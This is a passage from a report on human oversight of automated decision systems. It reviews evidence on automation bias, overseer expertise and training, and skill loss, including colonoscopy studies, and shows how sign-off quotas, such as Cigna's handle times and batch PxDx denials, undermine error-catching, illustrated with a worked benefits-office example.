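Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far each person moved towards the AI's figure, on a scale from zero (ignoring it) to one (adopting it). The average was 0.51, and the score fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience, for example from 5–10 years to 10–15 years. More experienced people relied less on the AI, but the measure combines good and bad advice, so a lower score could mean that they spotted its errors or that they were more resistant to its advice in general.

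The meta-analysis *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (2026) modestly supports the view that senior clinicians catch more of a system's errors. Junior clinicians using AI were less accurate than senior ones, but the difference was statistically significant only after adjustment for the type of scan. The difference is in accuracy across all cases, including those the AI got right, so most of it could come from skills unrelated to detecting the AI's mistakes.

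### Students, cadets and programmers

An overseer without expertise can make a system's decisions worse. In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), Sele and Chugunova ran an online experiment with 292 people, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich. Participants used nine facts about each of a set of American high-school students, such as favourite subject and family background, to predict how the student had ranked in a mathematics test. They received a prediction from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers made these two sources almost equally accurate and paid participants for getting close to the true result.

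For 108 participants, the prediction they received was final. The other 184 could change it, and did so 63% of the time. The final predictions were off by an average of 17.4 percentile ranks when participants could not change them and 18.0 when they could. This loss is small, but it is more troubling that participants changed only 60% of the predictions with large errors (at least 26 ranks off), compared with 64% of the others. They also made smaller changes when the error was large.

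A likely reason is that participants could not detect these errors from the nine facts they were shown, which were the same ones the model used. If a student with a weak profile did brilliantly in the test, an overseer could not tell from the profile that the prediction was far too low. An experienced American teacher might interpret the facts better, but would still need other information, such as recent classwork, to recognise an exceptional student. Sele and Chugunova accept that experts might make better corrections, but add that experts might also rely less on good recommendations.

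Studies that recruit the general public may exaggerate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the bias was strongest where participants had neither a stake in the task nor knowledge of it, such as online workers predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. It was much weaker or absent where experts did a task from their own work. The survey suggests that people paid per task have little incentive to check advice carefully. That can't be the whole explanation, because wrong suggestions still had a large effect on Dratsch's radiologists, who were doing a familiar task. According to the International AI Safety Report, automation bias also appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people must account for their decisions.

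In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice and could change their answer. The cadets knew more about AI and did better in practice rounds, with 77% correct compared with 52% for the public.

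In the easier rounds, where participants could check an AI's advice against a guide, cadets followed the advice and switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of all trials analysed, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those trials include ones where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. Military training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't confirm it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were students rather than experienced officers.

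In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are statements of what must be true when a program runs. Knowing the programming language did not make them reliable judges, and explanations in plain English did not help overall.

Experience seems to matter when developers submit AI-written code to a shared project. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (Asdaque, Haider and Malik, 2026) examines 22,953 proposed changes by 1,719 developers who used AI coding agents. Changes from less experienced developers drew 4.52 times as many review comments, stayed open 5.16 times as long and had a 31% lower acceptance rate. The researchers conclude that these developers leave more of the checking to others. Reviewers may be quicker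 to approve work from people they know, so comments and acceptances only roughly indicate how many errors each group let through.

In criminal justice, professionals may rarely disagree with a system. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* cites figures for RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Staff agree with it 96.8% of the time, although its positive predictive value is only 18%, so most of the people it marks as likely to reoffend do not. The agreement rate alone does not show how many errors staff missed, because the tool may be right about most of the people it rates as low risk. But it does show that employing professionals does not guarantee that they will challenge the output.

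### When experts reject correct advice

Expertise can also make people too reluctant to accept advice. Researchers call this under-reliance or, when the advice comes from a computer, algorithm aversion. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier findings that experts tend to discount even superior recommendations, while novices tend to follow poor ones. Experienced radiologists, for example, were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

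Preferring one's own judgement is sensible for someone who is usually right, but it becomes a problem when the system is better at the task or when the expert treats every disagreement as the system's mistake. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this.

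In the experiment, cadets rejected correct advice from the AI about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of trials compared with 45.1%. The cadets were better at resisting wrong advice, but this advantage did not extend to accepting correct advice. Some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer rather than distrustful of the AI.

The antidepressant experiment that the EDPS cites shows how serious this can be. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues gave 17 descriptions of patients with depression to 220 clinicians, 89% of whom were psychiatrists. Five descriptions came without a recommendation and 12 came with one from a simulated AI, which was wrong in a third of cases. Five specialists had scored each drug for each patient as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice.

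Clinicians' scores measured how well their treatment choices agreed with those of five specialists, not whether patients recovered. They averaged 0.357 without a recommendation from the AI, 0.384 with a correct one and 0.299 with a wrong one. Only the loss from wrong advice was large enough to distinguish from chance. Clinicians averaged 0.356 overall with the AI's help, but would have scored 0.667 if they had accepted every recommendation. Part of that gap may reflect reasonable disagreement with the specialists about treatment.

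Explanations did not solve the problem. When the recommendation was wrong, clinicians scored 0.298 with no explanation and 0.311 with an empty one, which said only that the AI had used the patient's diagnostic codes. They scored 0.327 when shown relevant prescribing rules and 0.262 when shown which features of the patient's history had supposedly led to the recommendation. Only the 0.262 was significantly below the clinicians' unaided score.

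Jacobs and colleagues asked clinicians how familiar they were with machine learning, though they did not compare novices with experts. Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with it chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, and those who said they were extremely familiar chose it 5% of the time. Clinicians who reported more familiarity were more confident but slightly less accurate. They rated themselves, and general familiarity with machine learning is different from knowing a particular system's weak points. Still, a deployer who chose overseers for their claimed knowledge of AI could end up with people who reject nearly every recommendation.

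A high catch rate is not enough to identify a good expert. Suppose the benefits office replaces its overseers, who catch 25 of the 50 wrong refusals each week, with senior officers who catch 35. The senior officers may be better at telling wrong refusals from correct ones, or they may be more suspicious of every refusal.

| | Original overseers | More suspicious officers | More discerning officers |
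|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 50 | 25 | 35 | 35 |
| False overrides, out of 950 | 19 | 60 | 19 |
| Wrong decisions remaining | 44 | 75 | 34 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.58 |
| Response bias (c) | 1.03 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

Both groups of senior officers catch 70% of the system's errors. But the suspicious officers leave 75 wrong decisions, more than the 50 there would be without overseers, so the office should not treat their suspicion as expertise.

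### Why years of experience are a poor guide

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), Yu, Moehring and colleagues analysed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. The radiologists estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, that each of 15 conditions was present, and the researchers measured how far each estimate was from a reference probability. On average, AI help moved some radiologists' estimates up to 1.4 points closer to the reference and others' up to 1.3 points further away.

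The researchers then tried to predict which radiologists would benefit. Those with more than six years' experience did not differ significantly from the rest. Neither specialising in chest radiology nor having used AI tools before made a reliable difference, and combining all three factors did not help.

Weaker radiologists did not reliably benefit more from AI either, although a simple analysis would have suggested that they did. A radiologist who happens to misjudge an X-ray badly when working alone will probably do better on it the next time, with or without AI, because such a chance error seldom recurs. If researchers use that X-ray to measure both the radiologist's skill and the benefit of AI, AI will seem to have helped a weak reader. When Yu and colleagues used separate X-rays for the two measurements, the relationship between skill and benefit was no longer significant. Studies that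 use the same X-rays for both can wrongly suggest that AI makes up for inexperience.

These results are compatible with the finding that experienced radiologists resist wrong suggestions better. AI predictions within 20 points of the truth improved radiologists' estimates by about 0.7 points, while those more than 80 points off made them 16.8 points worse. Errors that large were extremely rare, occurring in 371 readings, compared with more than 176,000 readings in the accurate range. The comparison by years of experience pools all predictions, so if experienced people gain less from good advice and lose less from bad advice, as in the aneurysm experiment, the two effects could cancel out.

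Years in a job are also only a rough measure of what a person knows. In the X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues, more experienced radiologists made more correct diagnoses overall, but years of experience did not predict who would follow wrong advice. A benefits officer with 20 years' service may know less about the software than a colleague who joined last year and has used it every day. The longer-serving officer may also never have learned which of their past decisions were wrong, and skills can fade when a system does most of the work.

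### What a deployer can infer

A deployer has good reason to require domain knowledge. Yu and colleagues found that radiologists who were more accurate without AI generally remained more accurate with it. A deployer can therefore learn more from asking candidates to decide real cases without AI than from looking at their years of experience. The benefits office could give each candidate old claims for which it already knows the right answers.

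Candidates also need to review decisions from the system itself, because their unaided skill doesn't show how they will respond to a wrong output. Yu and colleagues recommend measuring each radiologist's response to the AI on cases that resemble the local patients. The set should include correct decisions as well as wrong ones, or the most suspicious candidate will score highest. Asking people whether they trust AI is a poor substitute for this test. Radiologists in the X-ray study rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the supposed source made no significant difference to their diagnostic accuracy.

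One week of ordinary work is too little to tell a strong overseer from a weak one. Each overseer in the benefits office sees about ten wrong refusals a week, and someone whose true catch rate is 50% would catch between three and seven of them in about nine weeks out of ten.

If experts are scarce, the office must also decide which files they should see. It could have novices review all 1,000 refusals and send a senior officer only the 44 they want to change. The senior officer could then prevent up to 19 false overrides with little extra work, but would not see the 25 wrong refusals that the novices had approved. To catch any of those, the senior officer would also have to review some of the refusals the novices approved.

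## How overseers are trained and how their skill is lost

Even a capable benefits officer has to learn how a particular system goes wrong, and may slowly lose the ability to decide claims once the system decides most of them. Experiments show that people who have seen a system fail check it more carefully afterwards, although the effect is narrow. The evidence on loss of skill is more contested, and much of it concerns doctors who use AI to find growths in the bowel.

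### What training should cover

The EDPS wants training to cover how the system works, its limits, cases in which it was wrong, and how to respond to its most common failures. Overseers also need to know how to approve or reject an output, how to take back control, and what their review is for. When a question has no objectively correct answer, such as whether a comment is toxic, they need criteria for a good decision.

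Overseers learn more from a worked example than from a general warning that the software "may misread irregular income". In the benefits office, a trainer could hand out the file of the woman with the €1,500 back payment, let the overseers look for the mistake and then show them how the software added up her deposits. A second file should look similar but contain a correct refusal, such as that of a claimant whose large deposit really was one month's wages. Otherwise the overseers may learn to overturn every refusal that involves a large deposit.

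Overseers should also practise intervening, because the effort required affects whether people correct errors they could have found. The International AI Safety Report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra work. Practice can make an override quicker, but if an override form takes 20 minutes to fill in, the deployer needs to change it.

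Training should also cover which kind of mistake does more harm. The EDPS contrasts a bank that blocks a legitimate payment, which annoys a customer, with a hospital that misses a breast cancer. For the benefits office, suppose a wrongful refusal does w times as much harm as a wrongful payment. If the overseer can't find out anything more about a claim, they minimize expected harm by reversing a refusal whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds 1 / (1 + w). If w is 3, the threshold is 25%.

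The value of w can also change which overseers look better. The office's original overseers miss 25 errors a week and make 19 false overrides, while the more suspicious officers miss 15 and make 60. The total harm is 25w + 19 for the first group and 15w + 60 for the second, so the suspicious officers do less harm when w is above 4.1 and more when it is below. If managers only tell overseers to "stay alert", each overseer has to guess w.

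The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) warns that a change in a system's logic can make earlier training obsolete, and asks organisations to reassess their oversight procedures after each update. For example, if the provider changes the benefits software to recognise back payments, overseers who still look for the old error will waste time and may overturn correct refusals. Their training also won't have covered the new version's errors.

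### Practising on the system's failures

The EDPS relies on a laboratory experiment when it advises organisations to show overseers examples of failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey asked 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. A computer aid raised an alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis and a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults during practice.

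The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly but gave no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms during practice. Soon afterwards, when both groups had experienced a missed alarm, the aid missed another fault, and 22% and 18% overlooked it, respectively.

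The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of the students followed its diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Practice with missed alarms had reduced omission errors but not commission errors. An earlier experiment from the same laboratory had found the reverse: students who met wrong diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look for problems more often when the aid gave no alarm. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function of the aid. In the benefits office, overseers who practise only on wrong reasons for refusal may still overlook a missing page that the software failed to flag.

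*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a larger experiment with 88 students and a similar simulation. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the working session. When it gave all the students a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 (4.5%) followed it, compared with nine of the other 44 (20.4%). Students who had seen the early failure needed about 20 correct diagnoses before they trusted the aid again, but even then they kept checking almost everything.

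Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the relevant readings. The other five had opened them all, but four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". A log of which documents an overseer opened could therefore show a complete check even when the overseer took in very little.

Both experiments used students, a few hours of work and a simulation, so they can't show whether the benefit lasts for months in an office. Neither measured how often students rejected correct diagnoses, though exposure to errors can also make people too distrustful. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, includes cases in which clinicians' trust in a system fell sharply after they saw it err, even though it was performing within the expected range.

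At the benefits office's error rate, a realistic set of 40 refusals would contain two wrong ones, too few to teach much. A set with 20 wrong ones gives more practice but could leave overseers expecting half of all refusals to be wrong. Trainers can limit that risk by telling overseers the actual error rate.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, is much more pessimistic, concluding that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments fit this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some students followed wrong advice even after experiencing a failure. But they also suggest that experiencing a failure works better than a warning alone.

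### How skill fades

In her 1983 paper, Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave people an arbitrary collection of the remaining tasks, which are often the hardest. She also argued that skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator may lose their skill after years of monitoring a machine.

In a benefits office, the loss of skill might begin when the system takes over straightforward claims. Officers who once worked out dozens of incomes a week now read the software's calculations. They get slower at doing the sums and remember fewer of the rules. If managers then send them only the difficult files, they also forget what an ordinary claim looks like, which makes it harder to recognise an odd one. Officers hired after the change may never have decided a claim from start to finish.

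The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) makes the same argument about a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and may become less able to notice what a draft has left out. It suggests that better systems can weaken oversight, which is plausible because they leave people less to do. But the essay offers no new measurements, and experiments are needed to show how fast a skill fades.

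In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to take over. They did not recognise that the plane had stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The EDPS attributes the crash partly to the pilots' reliance on automation and their inadequate training for flying without it. One accident cannot show whether the pilots had lost a skill or had never properly learned it. The difference matters to a deployer because refresher sessions would help only if the skill had been lost.

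### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most discussed measurement of skill loss comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which examined the work of 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The AI marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. The doctors averaged 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

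After the centres introduced AI, they switched it on or off according to the date, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

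Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him, and he suspected over-reliance on AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI. A doctor used to waiting for a marker on the screen might search less widely when working without AI.

Other explanations are possible, because the study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Tired or hurried doctors could have found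 fewer adenomas with or without AI. Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead.

The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start, which can happen when an unusually good period is followed by an ordinary one. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. In a reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues described the work as a way of generating hypotheses and called for trials.

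A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
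|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, neither group's rate without AI differed significantly between the first and last periods, but this does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were gaining general experience during the trial, which could have hidden some loss.

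The two studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. That would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill, but the effect would still be a problem for an employer whose overseers work with the system every week.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) discusses a longer Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues. It reports that unaided detection at one centre did not decline over three years of AI use, and that doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. The research team included developers of the AI system. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice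 as often in the group without AI, and suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. If so, a detection rate that counts every adenoma equally could stay steady while doctors get worse at finding the most dangerous ones.

AI may even help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures in their later work. With so few doctors, individual talent could explain the difference.

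All these studies measured how well doctors find growths, and none measured how often they notice one that the AI has missed. A doctor's unaided skill probably affects how many of the AI's misses they catch, but it is not the same thing. The evidence is strong enough to justify monitoring overseers' unaided performance, but not to predict how much skill a benefits officer would lose.

### Deciding some cases without the system

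The most direct remedy is to keep practising. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. They argue that doctors may be moving attention to other useful tasks, and that this becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI fails. The World Economic Forum compares such practice to the rule that pilots must regularly fly without autopilot.

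Neither source measures whether the practice works, and the Polish results give some reason for doubt. Those centres already switched the AI off on some days, and after its introduction the doctors performed 648 of 1,382 colonoscopies without it. If AI caused the fall in detection, doing nearly half the work unaided did not prevent it. Deliberate practice with feedback might work better, because doctors do not find out what they have missed on an ordinary day without AI.

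Practice also takes time. If each of the five benefits overseers decided ten claims a week from scratch, at half an hour each, the office would need 25 extra hours a week or have to leave 150 refusals unreviewed. In medicine, patients seen without AI might also miss out on its benefits. Practice on old cases with known answers avoids that risk and lets people see their mistakes, but someone has to prepare the cases and check the answers.

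### Recording a judgement before seeing the output

The EDPS and the Dutch data protection authority both suggest that, for non-urgent decisions, overseers record their own decision before they see the system's. This keeps the output from anchoring their first judgement.

People who decide before seeing an AI's advice can still follow it when it is wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), which examined how people switched their diagnoses after AI feedback, incorrect feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. The researchers suggest that the radiographers' lower trust in AI may have anchored them to their first decision. Anchoring protects people against wrong advice but can also make them reject correct advice. To find out whether deciding first helps, researchers would need to assign some people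 to see the output before deciding and others to see it afterwards, and compare how often each group follows wrong advice and rejects correct advice.

The records are useful even if the order makes no difference. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists reassessed their own mammogram ratings after seeing an AI's output. Some changed a rating because the output showed them something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. A supervisor could use these reasons to tell whether a trainee had looked at the evidence again or had merely been reassured.

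If a first judgement added five minutes to each of the benefits office's 1,000 files, it would take about 83 hours a week, half as much again as the present workload. Doing it for a random tenth of the files would take about eight hours. The office would also have to mix in claims the system had approved, because the queue now contains only refusals and an overseer knows the system's answer before opening the file.

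### Rotation and tests of competence

The EDPS checklist also recommends rotating overseers between tasks so that they do not get too used to one, but it gives no measurement of the effect. In the benefits office, the five officers could take turns spending a week deciding new claims unaided while the other four reviewed refusals, so each would practise every fifth week. The office would have to find someone else to review 200 files or leave them unchecked, and an officer returning after a week away might not know that a local employer had just made a round of back payments. Rotating officers between two review queues would relieve boredom but give them no practice in deciding claims.

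Tests can show whether any of these measures is needed. Under the checklist, organisations should keep an up-to-date list of the skills each role requires and periodically test overseers without the system. The benefits office could give serving overseers the same test as candidates, in which they decide old claims unaided and check the system's decisions. A multiple-choice quiz about automation bias would test neither skill. Some organisations instead test overseers by planting known errors among live cases.

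A short test can identify an overseer who clearly cannot do the job, but not a gradual decline in skill. Even with 20 wrong refusals to find, an overseer whose catch rate has fallen from 50% to 40% will catch only two fewer on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most doctors in the study by Budzyń and colleagues had likewise performed too few colonoscopies to be compared reliably as individuals. The office would learn more by combining the results of all five overseers and repeating the test with new files of similar difficulty. It would also have to give the overseers working time to take the tests.

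## When overseers are judged by how many decisions they sign off

A competence test can show what an overseer can catch, but for most of the year a manager sees only what the office's software records. The easiest figure to find there is sign-off volume, the number of decisions an overseer approves or closes in a given time. If sign-off volume becomes a target, overseers may miss errors they know how to recognise, because they spend too little time on each file.

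### The case for counting

Slow review harms people too. Suppose the benefits office can't send out a refusal until an overseer has signed it, and the five overseers close only 800 of the 1,000 files that arrive each week. After ten weeks, 2,000 people are waiting. About 100 of them are entitled to the money, and the rest cannot appeal or look for other help until they have an answer. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) quotes the American health insurer Cigna making a similar argument, that requests for treatment are often urgent and that it wants patients to get the right care as quickly as possible.

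Sign-offs are also easy to count, since the software already records who closed each file and when. But to measure the catch rate, someone has to examine files again. Repeating the review of all 1,000 refusals would take another 167 hours. A sample of 100 would take about 17 hours and contain only about five errors, which is too few to judge an overseer by.

A count can also help a manager spot idleness. If overseers take files from the queue in random order and one closes 60 a week while the others close 200, the manager has good reason to ask why, though the count does not show whether the slow overseer is idle or unusually careful. The count also helps a manager work out how many overseers the office needs. Cigna told Rucker and Armstrong that this was the main purpose of its own figures.

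### From a quota to missed errors

Suppose the benefits office keeps only one of its five overseers and requires that person to sign off all 1,000 refusals in a 35-hour week. That leaves 2.1 minutes per file. A proper check takes ten minutes, so the overseer can properly check at most 210 files. Those files contain about ten wrong refusals, of which the overseer catches about five. The overseer signs off the other 790 files without reading them, so the errors in them go uncorrected.

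If the office then doubles the workload to 2,000 files, sign-offs double too. The overseer still has time for only 210 proper checks and still catches about five errors, although there are now 100.

| | Five overseers, 1,000 files | One overseer, 1,000 files | One overseer, 2,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-offs per overseer | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Files properly checked | 1,000 | 210 | 210 |
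| Errors caught | 25 of 50 | about 5 of 50 | about 5 of 100 |
| Catch rate | 50% | about 10% | about 5% |

The overseer in the last column is ten times as productive as each of the original five when judged by sign-offs. When there is too little time to check every file, the catch rate is h × T / (t × N), where h is the catch rate of a proper check, T is the time available, t is the time a proper check takes, and N is the number of files. For one overseer with 1,000 files, the catch rate is 0.5 × 2,100 / (10 × 1,000) = 0.105.

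This calculation overstates how many files an overseer can check, because it assumes that signing a file unread takes no time. If it takes one minute, an overseer with 1,000 files can properly check only 122 of them and catches about three errors. With 2,000 files, the overseer can properly check only 11 and in most weeks catches no errors.

The overseer could instead spend 2.1 minutes on every file. A misplaced comma may be obvious within seconds, but to find a back payment that the system has counted as one month's income, the overseer has to open the bank statement and redo the sum. At that pace, overseers would probably still catch errors like the misplaced comma but miss most errors like the back payment.

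Choosing carefully which files to check would help more. The flag described earlier marks 135 refusals a week, including 40 of the 50 wrong ones. An overseer who checked those first and spent the remaining time on 75 unmarked files would catch about 20 errors instead of five, if they still caught half the errors in the files they checked. Nearly all the errors in unmarked files would still get through.

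Time pressure can also make automation bias worse, according to a 2017 paper by Cummings that the EDPS cites. Even an overseer who has found an error may decide not to correct it, because filling in a 20-minute override form takes as long as signing off nine or ten files at 2.1 minutes each.

### Why effort moves to the task that counts

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why rewarding one part of a job can damage another. In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only some. If the tasks compete for the same time and energy, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores spends less time encouraging curiosity.

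In the simplest version of the model, the worker cares how much effort they make in total but not which task it goes to. If the measured task earns any reward, however small, the worker puts all their effort into that task. If the employer also needs the unmeasured task done, it does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus and rely on the effort the worker makes without one.

An overseer has to both close files and find errors, but a count of sign-offs measures only the first. Suppose a careless sign-off takes one minute, a proper check takes ten, and the office pays a bonus for each file closed. In ten minutes, the overseer can earn ten bonuses by signing off carelessly or one by checking properly. They therefore give up nine bonuses for each proper check, and will do one only if getting the decision right matters more to them than that money. Doubling the bonus doubles the amount they give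 up. Threatening to dismiss overseers with low counts has a similar effect.

Real overseers care which task their effort goes to, so few would stop checking entirely because of a small bonus. The model therefore predicts the direction of the change better than its size. It also implies an alternative to weaker rewards: separating easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks into different jobs. The benefits office could count the letters its clerks send and pay its overseers a flat salary, though it would then need another way to notice an idle overseer.

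### A speed score for doctors at Cigna

Cigna's doctors worked under something close to this arrangement, according to Rucker and Armstrong's reporting for the news organisation ProPublica and its partner The Capitol Forum. Debby Day was a medical director at Cigna, a doctor who decides whether the insurer will pay for treatment. She reviewed cases that nurses had marked for denial or were unsure about. Although the recommendations came from nurses rather than a computer, Day had an overseer's task of finding wrong denials before they took effect.

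Each month, Cigna sent more than 70 of these doctors a spreadsheet comparing their output. In early 2022, the spreadsheet listed a "handle time" of four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance and four and a half minutes for a decision about hospital discharge. Cigna said these were average times, but Day and others understood them as limits.

The spreadsheet also gave each doctor a percentage score. The reporters could reproduce 87% of the scores exactly by multiplying the number of cases by the time allotted to each and dividing by the hours worked. By this formula, a doctor who spends ten minutes on every four-minute case scores 40%. In October 2020 Cigna told Day to raise her score to at least 70% or risk dismissal. To score 70% on four-minute cases, a doctor can spend an average of 5.7 minutes on each.

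Day took longer because she read the records, and she told the reporters about errors she had found in them. In one case, a nurse had entered a mother's name instead of her newborn's, and it was the newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation. In another, a nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck when the patient's injury was to the hip. Catching these errors added nothing to Day's score. She said that she and others asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, but nobody would tell them.

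Cigna disputed much of this. It called Day a disgruntled former employee and said it did not allow doctors to "rubber stamp" a nurse's recommendation. It also denied that doctors' pay depended on handle times, but in a 2019 email Day's manager had listed transaction volume among the factors that determined raises, bonuses and stock awards. Cigna said the reporters' copy of the spreadsheet was inaccurate and that their formula might be too, but did not explain how.

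The two sides also disagree about which decisions a hurried doctor would make. Cigna argued that approving every claim would be much quicker, because a denial requires a closer look at the clinical data and a letter. Day and another former medical director said that denying was quicker, because the nurse had already written the wording and the doctor only had to paste it in. Former staff called this "click and close", a term Cigna said it did not know. Both sides assume that a doctor short of time will choose the outcome that takes the fewest steps. In the benefits office, upholding the refusal would take the fewest steps.

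The emails and spreadsheets are good evidence that Cigna measured speed and that managers pressured a slow doctor. The evidence about how other doctors responded is weaker because it comes from a few former employees. Without error rates for fast and slow doctors, no one can say how many wrong denials the score caused.

### Denials in 1.2 seconds

A different process at Cigna led to much faster decisions. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", software that checks whether the treatment on a bill matches a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. If it doesn't, the claim goes to a medical director for denial. Former employees said these doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. One said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

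Internal records showed more than 300,000 such denials over two months in 2022, with doctors spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At four minutes per case, the denials would have taken 20,000 hours.

One of these denials was for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. The test had confirmed a deficiency, but Cigna called it medically unnecessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. A doctor who had opened the file at the start could have seen the test result.

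Cigna (2023) publicly replied that PxDx was simple software, not artificial intelligence, and that it helped pay doctors faster. Cigna said the review takes place after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from getting care. The review covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and Cigna automatically pays the vast majority of the claims reviewed. PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims, and most patients pay nothing extra as a result. These conditions limit the harm a wrong denial can do, but Cigna's reply does not show how many denials were wrong or how a doctor could have noticed an error in 1.2 seconds.

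Courthouse News reported that a judge dismissed some claims in a class action over PxDx but let others proceed, without deciding whether they were true. The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which also mentions a second class action in Connecticut.

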